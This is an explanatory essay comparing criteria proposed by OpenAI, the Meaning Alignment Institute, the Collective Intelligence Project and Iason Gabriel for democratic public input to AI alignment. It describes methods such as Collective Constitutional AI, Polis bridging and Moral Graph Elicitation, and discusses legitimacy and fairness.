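# Criteria for democratic and pluralistic input to AI alignment, and whether any list of them can be neutral

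## Background: how public values are gathered for AI systems

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions or values. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have mostly decided for themselves what this means in practice. Since 2023, several groups have tried to involve the public. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The Meaning Alignment Institute, with support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, used a chatbot to interview five hundred Americans about their values. OpenAI has since surveyed people in 19 countries about how its models should answer.

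As these methods appeared, people also wrote lists of criteria that the methods or their results should meet, such as legitimacy or resistance to manipulation. Some of these people had also built one of the methods, so their lists may not be a fair way to compare them.

### Why someone has to choose

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits alignment into the technical question of how to build a system that reliably follows a given set of values and the normative question of which values those should be. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) still starts from this split, but does not treat alignment as solely an engineering or philosophical problem.

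The choice of training method may favor some values over others. Gabriel therefore doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and add the values afterwards. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This closely resembles utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It is much less like a morality of rights, on which it is wrong to do certain things to a person however much good would result.

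Gabriel argues that a system that learns values by watching people still depends on a choice about values, because someone has to decide whose behavior it should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. People can also be mistaken, so what they do or believe does not settle what anyone ought to do.

Making an AI system more intelligent doesn't obviously settle which values it should follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts ethics with mathematics, where there are objective tests of success and a capable model can often do without detailed rules. What counts as "helpful and safe" depends on trade-offs between values, which intelligence alone does not determine. Even if a sufficiently intelligent system could discover moral truth, as someone who believes in moral truth might argue, people who disagreed with its findings would want a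 reason to live under them. This is roughly why Gabriel sets aside the search for the true moral theory and looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

When developers don't ask the public, someone still chooses the model's values. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists the people who shaped its model: the labelers OpenAI hired, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and the customers whose prompts supplied the training data. The paper does not claim that any of these groups was the right source of values.

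### Process, target, training and behavior

Debates about public input often conflate four things. The *input process* collects people's views and combines them into an *alignment target*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines this target as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, which is a score used in training. The *training method* adjusts the model to raise that score. The model's *behavior* is what it then does with real users.

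OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey the company ran that year, in which about 1,000 participants ranked four candidate answers to each of a set of prompts on contentious subjects and explained their rankings. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and a language model did the same in a parallel attempt. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The rankings and the review are both part of the input process, although the public took no part in the review, and the Spec is the target. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

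A model's behavior can also differ from its target. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. No training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it likewise warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. So evidence that people liked an input process is not yet evidence about how the model behaves, and a model may behave well even if nobody outside the company ever discussed its target.

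### Raters, constitutions and Polis

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores new answers. Training then adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The alignment target is the set of comparisons. Each one records which answer the rater preferred, but Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell from this what value the rater was acting on.

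Constitutional AI replaces most of the raters' comparisons with written principles. A language model judges answers by a principle in the form "Choose the response that...", and its judgments become training data. Together the principles form a constitution, which the AI system being trained is meant to follow. The company usually writes it, as Anthropic does for Claude. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the current version directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

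*Collective Constitutional AI* (CCAI) uses the same method but changes who supplies the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, to use a modified version of Polis.

Polis is an open-source website for large asynchronous consultations. The organizer writes some seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time, respond with agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements, but they do not reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software processes the votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant never saw a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map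 using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, and sorts participants who are close together on the map into two to five opinion groups.

The groups matter because Polis can rank statements by support across them, which is the idea known as bridging. For a statement $s$, the group-aware consensus is the product over groups of the estimated chance that a member agrees:

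$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Take an invented conversation with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B:

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A plain count of votes ranks X first, but bridging ranks Y first because most of group B does not support X. Small and colleagues present bridging as some protection against tyranny of the majority.

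The result depends on how the software draws the groups, though. Huang and colleagues found two groups, and their effective cut-off for including a statement was a score of 0.723. If all groups are equally favorable, reaching that score takes about 85 percent agreement in each of two groups, or about 94 percent in each of five. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists the limit of two to five groups among the developers' choices that restrict what a conversation can show. The organizer's seed statements and moderation policy also shape the result. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether the standard clustering method is sound for this purpose, given that algorithms with fairer objectives exist. In the CCAI data, 38,252 votes spread over 1,002 people and 275 statements fill at most about one cell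 of the table in seven, so the results depend heavily on averages.

Huang and colleagues arrived at the 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant entries from an original 1,127. Among the entries they counted as irrelevant was one participant's request that the AI report illegal activity, because no change to a constitution would give the model the means to do it. The training method therefore limited what the public could ask for, which is a small example of Gabriel's doubt about the simple thesis.

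The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's published constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them to fit the training format, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The models differed only in their constitution, so the researchers could attribute differences in behavior to it.

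### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues, who work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, think that Polis gathers the wrong material. Among the statements that did well in CCAI is "The AI should always do the right thing", which two people can agree with while having nothing else in common. They want to collect values, which, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define as the criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. When someone chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, allowing for an intimate conversation may be a value in this sense, while being open is only a practical requirement.

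Their process, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), starts from a *scenario*, a message that a user might send to a chatbot. The organizers supplied three. In one, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. A language model also writes short labels, called *contexts*, for the morally relevant aspects of the scenario, such as "When motivation is an issue".

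A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviews each participant about what the assistant should consider in its answer. People tend to reply with rules or slogans. The chatbot has instructions to ask what good the rule is meant to protect, about a time the participant lived by it, or about someone they admire who does. It keeps returning to what the person paid attention to when choosing.

It drafts a *values card* from the answers, with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. One card from the parenting scenario is titled "Inspiring Discipline" and lists examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that follows. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of real interest, and chances to guide the person toward a passion.

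Before a new card enters the pool, the software looks for existing cards with a similar meaning, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. On paper, two cards match only if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

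Participants then judge which value card is *wiser* in a context, rather than voting on which they like better. Klingefjord and colleagues define value A as wiser than value B for a person if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it against something else that matters. Since few people could apply this definition without help, GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. For discipline and curiosity, it first names a good that both are about (achievement and personal growth), then what the second value makes clearer about the first (curiosity can be the stronger motive), then how each item on the first card changes. In the resulting story, the narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted. Then a conversation about astronomy with a friend led to hours of happy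 research that the narrator didn't have to force.

Each participant reads three such stories and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the software draws an *edge*, an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, labeled with the context. Participants agreed on an arrow from discipline to curiosity when motivation is the issue. They did not agree on one between curiosity and a third value, fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two values a shift in focus, because the person is turning to a different good, and they do not count it as a gain in wisdom.

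The cards and edges together make up the *moral graph*. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their incoming links. An edge from a value that many other edges point to counts for more than an edge from a value with few, so different participants' judgments build on each other. The 500 participants, who took a median of 15 minutes, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 edges.

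GPT-4 is used in nearly every step of this process, and its use seems most delicate in the stories. The astronomy story makes a good case for curiosity, but it would be just as easy to write one about a student who drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until daily practice gets her through a physics degree. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model may bias the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing one can sway people.

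The moral graph paper defines an alignment target but doesn't train a model on it. It sketches ways to do so, and its sample dialogue comes from a GPT-4 that looks up suitable cards as it goes. CCAI did train a model. These papers can therefore be used to compare the two projects' input processes and targets, but not how well their models would behave.

### Criterion, measure and method

A *criterion* is a property that someone says a process or its product needs, for instance that the people a model affects endorse its values. A *measure* is an observation that people take as a sign of the property, such as the share of participants who answer 4 or 5 on a five-point survey question. A *method* is a procedure that people can run, such as MGE or CCAI. Someone can accept the criterion but think the survey question is a poor sign of it, or accept both and prefer another method.

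How well CCAI worked depends heavily on how it is measured. Huang and colleagues wanted the model's behavior to be consistent with the public's preferences for it, but they had no direct measure of this and report various standard tests instead. On a test of social bias, the model with the public constitution did better than the other model on all nine dimensions, which fits the public's emphasis on impartiality. On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans across the political spectrum, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. The public's request for impartiality may therefore have made the model's opinions less like the public's own. Whether that counts for or against CCAI depends on what "consistent with a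 public's preferences" means, and more data from the same two tests would not settle that question.

It is harder to notice when a criterion really specifies a method. For example, if an alignment target must consist of separate values, each with the contexts in which it applies, a moral graph meets the criterion by definition and a list of general principles fails it, before anyone has trained or tested anything. If the criterion is instead that users can find out why a model answered as it did, a moral graph might help, but so might a constitution with worked examples, and one would have to try them to find out.

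## The four sources of criteria and what each one judges

OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Collective Intelligence Project and Gabriel have each written down what public input to AI should achieve, but each was judging a different kind of thing. OpenAI was choosing between grant applications, and the Institute was designing a data structure for training models. The Collective Intelligence Project wants to change how companies and governments make decisions about AI, and Gabriel was looking for a fair way to pick moral principles. If one of them leaves out a criterion, that may be because the criterion doesn't apply to what they were judging.

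### Eight factors for reviewing grant applications

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defines this as a process in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome via a transparent decision making process". Applicants could choose how the group would decide. OpenAI's examples include majority voting, elected representatives, a randomly selected jury, and liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust.

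Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and release its code as open source. Teams had about three months to build a prototype, run it and write it up, between the grant decisions on July 14 and the deadline for public reports on October 20. They could choose from a list of policy questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, or what an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". OpenAI limited the questions to model behavior so that it could change a model to follow a team's recommendations and compare it with the original. The results were not binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI cared more about better processes than about the specific answers.

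OpenAI listed eight factors for reviewing the applications:

- *Evaluation*: ways to measure the quality of the method, such as participant satisfaction or shifts in polarization.
- *Robustness*: ways to prevent or deal with trolling, fake accounts and other inappropriate behavior.
- *Inclusiveness and representativeness*: strategies for including people from diverse backgrounds, with different levels of familiarity with AI.
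- *Empowerment of minority opinions*: ways for unpopular views to get a hearing, and for smaller groups to influence matters of significant concern to them.
- *Effective moderation*: ways to keep a range of views in the discussion, tell useful contributions from off-topic ones, and stop moderators' biases from affecting the process.
- *Scalability*: a preference for processes that people can run online, even at the cost of some benefits of meeting in person.
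- *Actionability*: how far someone can act on the information that the process produces.
- *Legibility*: how easy the process is to understand and trust.

These are mostly questions about a plan. A reviewer can check whether an application has a strategy for recruiting people who know little about AI, but can't yet check whether the strategy works. OpenAI published no weights or minimum scores, and under *evaluation* it encouraged teams to invent their own measures of success. This seems reasonable for a funder who wants many different ideas, but it would be a poor way to rank ten finished processes, because each team could have measured something different.

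The eight factors did little to determine which teams received grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, including far more than ten from qualified teams. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance then picked ten teams with a range of backgrounds and approaches. That range isn't one of the eight factors and couldn't be, because it is a property of the whole set of grants rather than of any single application.

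The factors also fall short of OpenAI's own definition of a democratic process, in which participants deliberate and then decide. No factor measures how well participants deliberate or requires that the decision be theirs. OpenAI also named several things that can undermine such processes, but there is no separate factor for two of them, poorly informed participants and "participation washing" (roughly, consulting people for show).

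### Six criteria for an alignment target

In March 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute published six criteria in the same paper that introduced Moral Graph Elicitation. They wanted to judge alignment targets, such as constitutions, sets of raters' comparisons and their own moral graph. Three of the criteria concern how well the target steers a model:

- *Fine-grained*: the values in the target give meaningful guidance on how the model should behave.
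- *Generalizable*: the values transfer well to situations nobody has seen before.
- *Scalable*: the values become wiser as more people take part.

The other three concern whether the target is politically workable:

- *Robust*: a third party with plenty of resources would find it hard to influence the target.
- *Legitimate*: the people a model affects recognize and endorse the values used to align it.
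- *Auditable*: people can explore and interpret the target.

Earlier in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues also give three requirements for the values that make up a target. People must be able to understand the values, the values must be clear enough to judge a model's behavior by, and it must be possible to combine them. These requirements are part of the case against using free-form comments like those Polis collects. "The AI should be fun", for example, is easy to understand but hard to judge an answer by.

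Klingefjord and colleagues say that a target *must* have all six properties, but also that each is a matter of degree and that a target could always have more of it. These claims are hard to reconcile without a minimum for each property, and the paper gives none. In practice, the list works better for comparing two targets than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

The criteria also overlap. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a scalable target as one that stays fine-grained and generalizable as more people contribute, and they see auditability as part of how a target becomes legitimate and robust. A constitution that is hard to audit could therefore lose points on auditability, legitimacy and robustness for the same fault. Counting how many of the six criteria each target meets would count some qualities more than once.

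Two of the six criteria, legitimacy and scalability, also depend on the process that produced the data structure. Suppose that 500 members of the public produce a moral graph and three employees of an AI company write an identical one. The two graphs are equally fine-grained, and a model trained on either would behave in the same way. But people might well accept the first and reject the second, because legitimacy depends partly on where the values came from. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish *input legitimacy*, which depends on whether participants think the organizers consulted the right people and counted their input properly, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on how good the results are. Scalability can't be judged from the graph alone either, because testing it requires repeating the process with more people. So the Institute's list judges an input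 process as well as a target, though the Institute presents it as a list for targets.

### Commitments in place of a list

The Collective Intelligence Project has published commitments about how to run its consultations, which it calls *alignment assemblies*, and about what AI companies and governments should eventually look like. It has no formal list of criteria, and a list reconstructed from these commitments is less exact than the other three.

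Its first commitment was to influence real decisions. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of the first assemblies, described the organization's task as "connecting the public to power". "Power" meant AI developers, the companies that supply their hardware and cloud computing, their investors, and policymakers. The organization wanted results within months, because working out what is good for the public can otherwise take decades, as it has with social media.

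The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists four things to settle before an assembly begins: the change the organizers want to achieve, the people they will convene, the questions they will ask, and the tools they will use. The intended change is meant to determine the other three. The assembly with Anthropic was to end with training a model, and the one with Taiwan's digital ministry was meant to inform the government's policy on generative AI. The Creative Commons Foundation, which publishes free copyright licenses, wanted to know how to respond when developers train AI on work under those licenses. The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't commit to one method, because a process for auditing training data might look nothing like one for advising a regulator.

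Designing an assembly around a decision also limits what people can say in it. In June 2023, about 1,000 Americans wrote and ranked statements about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe, to produce a list of risks for OpenAI to measure. The organizers' editorial rules covered offensive and nonsensical entries, but also statements that nobody could act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That opinion is clear, and a government could act on it. It was unusable only because the audience was a company that builds AI. OpenAI's factor of *actionability* has the same weakness, because what counts as actionable depends on who will act.

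The link to a decision didn't guarantee much either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* records that OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience" for the results. OpenAI's published response promised to explore public input further, but Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* points out that the response didn't describe any specific steps. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that most such processes, including its own, have been advisory and "create little accountability".

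The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) covers much more than consultations. It defines democracy as a set of adaptive, accountable institutions that act on information from many sources, provide public goods, and protect people's freedom, wellbeing and autonomy. It describes three conditions for democratic AI by 2030. People's ability to make decisions together would have improved about as fast as AI. Continuing public input would govern important AI systems. The organizations that develop AI would be structured to serve the public, with checks on concentrated power and no monopoly over data or computing.

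On this view, public input is "necessary but not sufficient". The organization suggests that a commitment by AI companies to share their profits might do more for people's lives than democratic input would. It also wants people to be able to opt out of AI systems. Neither profit-sharing nor the ability to opt out is a property of a consultation, a constitution or a moral graph.

The Collective Intelligence Project also considers when the public should have its say. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen 2023), its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, explain that there is no use in asking the public to design tests for AI models, but that the tests should reflect what the public worries about. The organization later proposed involving the public early, when values are in dispute, and experts later, when the work is mostly about carrying out a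 decision. No other proposer has a criterion quite like this one for dividing up a decision.

### Six qualities of a fair process, and three routes

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, published his criteria in 2020, before any of these methods existed. He wrote them out of concern that whoever chose the principles for AI would impose their views on everyone else, not to compare methods or award grants.

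Ideally, Gabriel writes, the process would be *procedurally fair*, giving no party an arbitrary advantage. It would be *concrete* enough to produce detailed guidance, *stable and robust*, so that the principles last, and *comprehensive*, leaving few gaps. It would be *genuinely inclusive*, taking in the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. It could also handle *widespread moral error*. Most people in the past accepted practices that now look like serious injustices, and people today may be making similar mistakes, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

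He discusses three routes to such principles, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask of the public.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Gabriel takes this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it an *overlapping consensus*. One could align an AI system with the principles of justice that its own society accepts. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, because some societies accept oppressive practices, societies with decent principles still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. He therefore considers human rights as a candidate for principles that people share globally. One person may support them because human life is sacred and another because they promote welfare, but both can accept an AI system that respects them.

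The most widely accepted rights give an AI system the least guidance. Many people agree that nobody should be subject to physical violence, but this rules out only some actions and doesn't determine which goals a system should pursue. A right to health care or education would give more guidance but has less support around the world. Gabriel finds a similar problem in published codes of AI ethics. A survey of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant. Companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of author, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

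The second route is a thought experiment, also from Rawls. People choose principles for AI from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Since nobody can favor their own side, whatever they choose is fair. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure that they would insist on human control. They might also object to large gaps between those who gain and those who lose from AI. A strong version of this objection would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. But they would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that helps run a public service, so the thought experiment has to specify the kind of AI.

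The third route is social choice, the study of how to turn many people's views into one decision. Gabriel describes two versions. In the first, an AI system continuously collects people's ethical preferences and adds them up. But preferences are often inconsistent, and theorems beginning with the economist Kenneth Arrow's show that no rule for combining individual rankings satisfies every condition that seems reasonable. In the second, people discuss and vote on the principles themselves. The paradoxes of voting remain, but people have actually endorsed the result, unlike in a thought experiment. Gabriel thinks this endorsement makes the principles binding in a way that a good argument for them would not.

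Each route has trouble meeting some of Gabriel's six qualities. Human rights have broad support but may not be concrete. Principles chosen behind the veil of ignorance are fair by construction, but the process is hard to call inclusive because nobody's actual opinions went into it. A vote can include everybody and still approve a shared moral error. This may be why Gabriel suggests combining the routes rather than choosing one.

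Surveys and votes such as CCAI belong mainly to the third route, although bridging also partly resembles the first, because it looks for what different groups already share. Klingefjord and colleagues don't want to add up views at all. They argue that averages hide both the contexts in which people hold their values and moral learning, since the wisest value may not yet be the most common. Markets and bargaining keep more detail but work poorly for very large groups. Their preferred model is Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared object and ultimately approve of it. Gabriel doesn't discuss this option, but it still relies on people's votes at many points, and those votes need a counting rule.

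### Matching the lists

The table below groups the criteria by what someone might want from public input. A dash means the proposer has no such criterion, even if they mention the subject elsewhere. The entries for the Collective Intelligence Project are reconstructed from its commitments.

| What someone might want | OpenAI | Klingefjord and colleagues | Collective Intelligence Project | Gabriel |
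| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Object judged* | *A proposed process, in a grant application* | *A data structure for training* | *Assemblies and the institutions around them* | *A process for choosing principles* |
| Broad participation | Inclusiveness and representativeness | Part of *legitimate* | The right public for the question; more countries and languages | Genuinely inclusive |
| Influence for minorities | Empowerment of minority opinions | — | Guaranteed voice for affected groups, in some cases | — |
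| No unfair advantage | Effective moderation | Part of *legitimate* | Checks on concentrated power | Procedurally fair |
| Acceptance or trust | Legibility | Legitimate | Legitimate processes, as an aim | Stable and robust |
| Usable guidance | Actionability | Fine-grained | Link to a concrete decision | Concrete |
| Coverage of new cases | — | Generalizable | — | Comprehensive |
| Resistance to interference | Robustness | Robust | — | — |
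| Openness to inspection | Legibility | Auditable | Accountability | — |
| Benefit from, or room for, more people | Scalability | Scalable | AI tools for larger consultations | — |
| Measurement of quality | Evaluation | — | Evaluation of trained models | — |
| Repeated input | — | — | Feedback loops | — |
| Power over the decision | — | — | Input that compels action | — |
| Shared benefits | — | — | Benefits broadly shared | — |
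| Correction of shared moral error | — | Partly, in *scalable* | — | Ability to deal with moral error |

Two entries in the same row can mean different things. OpenAI uses *scalability* mainly to refer to running a process online, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues call a target *scalable* only if its values get wiser as people join. The word "robust" appears in two rows because Gabriel uses it for principles that last, while the other two use it for resistance to interference.

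Many of the dashes are there because the sources judge different things. Each grant team worked on one or a few policy questions, so OpenAI had little reason to ask whether the answers would cover every future situation. The Institute does have to ask, because an alignment target has to guide a model through all of its conversations. *Evaluation* is a reasonable requirement for a research team but not for a moral graph, which can't evaluate itself. Gabriel has no criterion about trolls or fake accounts, probably because two of his three routes don't involve a public vote that anyone could disrupt.

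Moral Graph Elicitation is a good test case because it began as one of OpenAI's ten grant projects. A reviewer for OpenAI would have asked how the team planned to recruit its 500 participants. Klingefjord and colleagues asked whether the resulting 85 values could guide a chatbot's answer to a worried parent. The Collective Intelligence Project would presumably ask which company had agreed to use the graph, and Gabriel would ask whether the process favored anyone's moral outlook. The project could do well on the first two questions and badly on the last two without the four sources contradicting each other.

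But sources that judge the same thing still disagree on some points, including power. OpenAI's grant program and the alignment assemblies both judge consultations, yet a process could meet all eight of OpenAI's factors without affecting any decision. The Collective Intelligence Project would count that as a failure, though its own assemblies have often had the same problem.

Klingefjord and colleagues call a target legitimate if the people it affects endorse its values, but Gabriel holds that everyone might endorse a value and still be wrong. The Institute partly answers this by having participants judge which values are wiser, and adding participants is supposed to lead to wiser values. That helps if some people already recognize the error and can persuade the rest. If nobody does, a larger sample will contain the same mistake.

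Stability is a less clear case. Gabriel wants principles that people continue to endorse after seeing them in practice, while the Collective Intelligence Project wants continuing input, which is useful only if the results can change. One could reconcile these by keeping a few lasting principles and revising the detailed rules often. But somebody would have to decide what should be lasting and what should be open to revision, and none of the four lists contains a criterion for that.

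### What the proposers did next

In January 2024, OpenAI reported that many of its grant teams had found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. It concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture people's more fundamental values, and sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real changes in their views. This concern with stability is close to a ninth factor. Some participants were also nervous about the use of AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process relied on it, which adds a requirement to *legibility*. OpenAI presented its lessons under new headings and did not score the ten teams against the original eight factors.

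OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it into the company's models. The team was to run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI's 2025 survey found broad agreement with the company's Model Spec. By the 2023 list's criteria, the survey did well on *actionability* because its results became proposed edits to a document that OpenAI already used. It also went further on *inclusiveness* than CCAI and Moral Graph Elicitation, since it recruited in 19 countries and they used US-only samples.

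OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process ended with participants deciding on an outcome, but in the 2025 project OpenAI's reviewers made the decisions. The public influenced a real document but had no say in the final decision. OpenAI described the project as "public input", which seems more accurate than "democratic process". The company did not break a promise, since it had never said that its early experiments would be binding.

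The Collective Intelligence Project has mostly widened its aims. In early 2023, it planned to ask the public about the risks of AI and about how models should behave when values conflict. A year later, it also wanted public input into whether companies release a model and how they respond to incidents after release. It proposed permanent councils inside AI companies to represent the public, and hoped to see assemblies in five more regions during 2024. Its review of 2024, titled *2024*, describes a choice between AI systems that reflect plural cultural values and systems that standardize them. Reflecting plural values goes further than recruiting a more international sample, because people from many countries could still end up with one set of values for everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project now also runs Global Dialogues, a program of international consultations on AI that has published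 its results and a white paper.

It is less clear whether the organization has come closer to public input that compels action. In its roadmap, the Collective Intelligence Project says that the version of Claude released on March 4, 2024 "was based on the constitution we created". If so, this would be a rare case of a public consultation shaping a major commercial model. But this is the organization's own claim, and the experiment itself established only that Anthropic had trained a separate research model on the public's principles. Even if Anthropic used some of those principles in its product, it was free to choose which ones and to drop them later.

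Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute define a *robust* process as one that can resist a third party with plenty of resources, but their study covers only persuasion, factional loyalty and ideological slogans among people who mean well. They left hackers and sophisticated bad actors to later work. A process could therefore pass their test of robustness without anyone having tried to rig it.

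## Legitimacy, representation and the position of minorities

Calling a process legitimate can mean that people accept it or its result as rightful (*perceived legitimacy*), or that it is rightful whether or not people accept it (*justified legitimacy*). People can wrongly believe that a fair election was rigged or that a rigged one was fair. A survey measures only perceived legitimacy, but it can be some evidence of justified legitimacy if the respondents understood how the process worked and had something to lose by it.

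This distinction cuts across the one that Klingefjord and colleagues draw between input and output legitimacy. They define input legitimacy entirely by what participants believe. Their definition of output legitimacy mixes belief with fact, because outcomes must compare well with those of other known processes, seem to be good compromises among the interested groups, and be verifiable in some way. It helps to ask about input and output in both senses:

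| | Perceived | Justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Do people believe that the organizers consulted the right group and counted its views properly? | Did the organizers actually do so? |
| Output | Are people content with how the model behaves? | Does the model behave acceptably toward everyone it affects? |

Evidence for one of these four is not evidence for the others. For example, participants may enjoy a consultation and trust the organizers even though the sample left out the people most likely to object.

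### What the proposers mean by it

The endorsement that Klingefjord and colleagues ask for is mostly perceived legitimacy. They draw on work in political theory and sociology about how people come to see their rules and rulers as legitimate, and they test the criterion by asking people. Asking makes the criterion easy to measure, but a more persuasive interviewer would also raise the score.

None of OpenAI's eight factors for grant applications is called legitimacy. The closest are representative participation and the empowerment of minority opinions. Whether a process has these properties does not depend on what its participants believe, so they are closer to the justified sense of legitimacy, but they concern only the input.

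The Collective Intelligence Project puts more weight on giving people a real share in decisions. It demands this of future institutions but has mostly not achieved it in its own assemblies.

Gabriel wants principles that people can endorse on reflection although they disagree about morality. He has since developed this into a fuller argument about justification with Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google. The argument of Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, runs roughly as follows:

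1. AI systems work in many different settings, and what they do affects several parties at once.
2. There are two familiar accounts of what AI should be aligned with. One is human intentions, and the other is the trio of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Both are incomplete, because neither gives a system enough guidance when it has to deal with several parties.
3. The operation of an AI system needs a justification that addresses the people it affects. Neither account takes this need seriously.
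4. In a pluralistic society, those people hold different beliefs about what is valuable, so a justification that works only for people with one set of beliefs will not do.
5. Fair processes can produce principles that meet this standard.
6. The principles that come out of fair processes are therefore the right alignment target.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write to a tenant who is behind on the rent. The landlord may want to frighten the tenant, and an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't determine how hard the assistant should press for the money. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers principles that set out the proper scope of each party's claims. Someone would still have to choose those principles, and the report's best answer is a fair process of social deliberation whose results people actively endorse. The report expresses hope for fairer and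 more participatory processes in the future.

One can accept the second step and still doubt the third. A church or a vegetarian restaurant doesn't owe everyone who disagrees with it a justification for its rules. The demand for justification seems stronger for a system that people can't easily avoid, such as one that a court or an employer uses. The fifth step depends on what makes a process fair, and people who disagree about values may disagree about that too. Accounts of how much the approach would deliver also differ. Gabriel promises a "fuller" set of principles for AI in the summary of a talk he gave in January 2025, but the word is "complete" in the summary that names Keeling as co-author. "Fuller" is easier to believe, because real deliberation usually leaves some questions open.

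For Gabriel and Keeling, it isn't enough that people endorse a set of values. The endorsement has to come from a process that was fair to those who would have preferred something else. That process doesn't have to be a vote. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned Rawls's thought experiment into an actual experiment. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, some people chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position, and others chose knowing it. Those who didn't know their position more often picked principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from political orientation or attitudes to risk.

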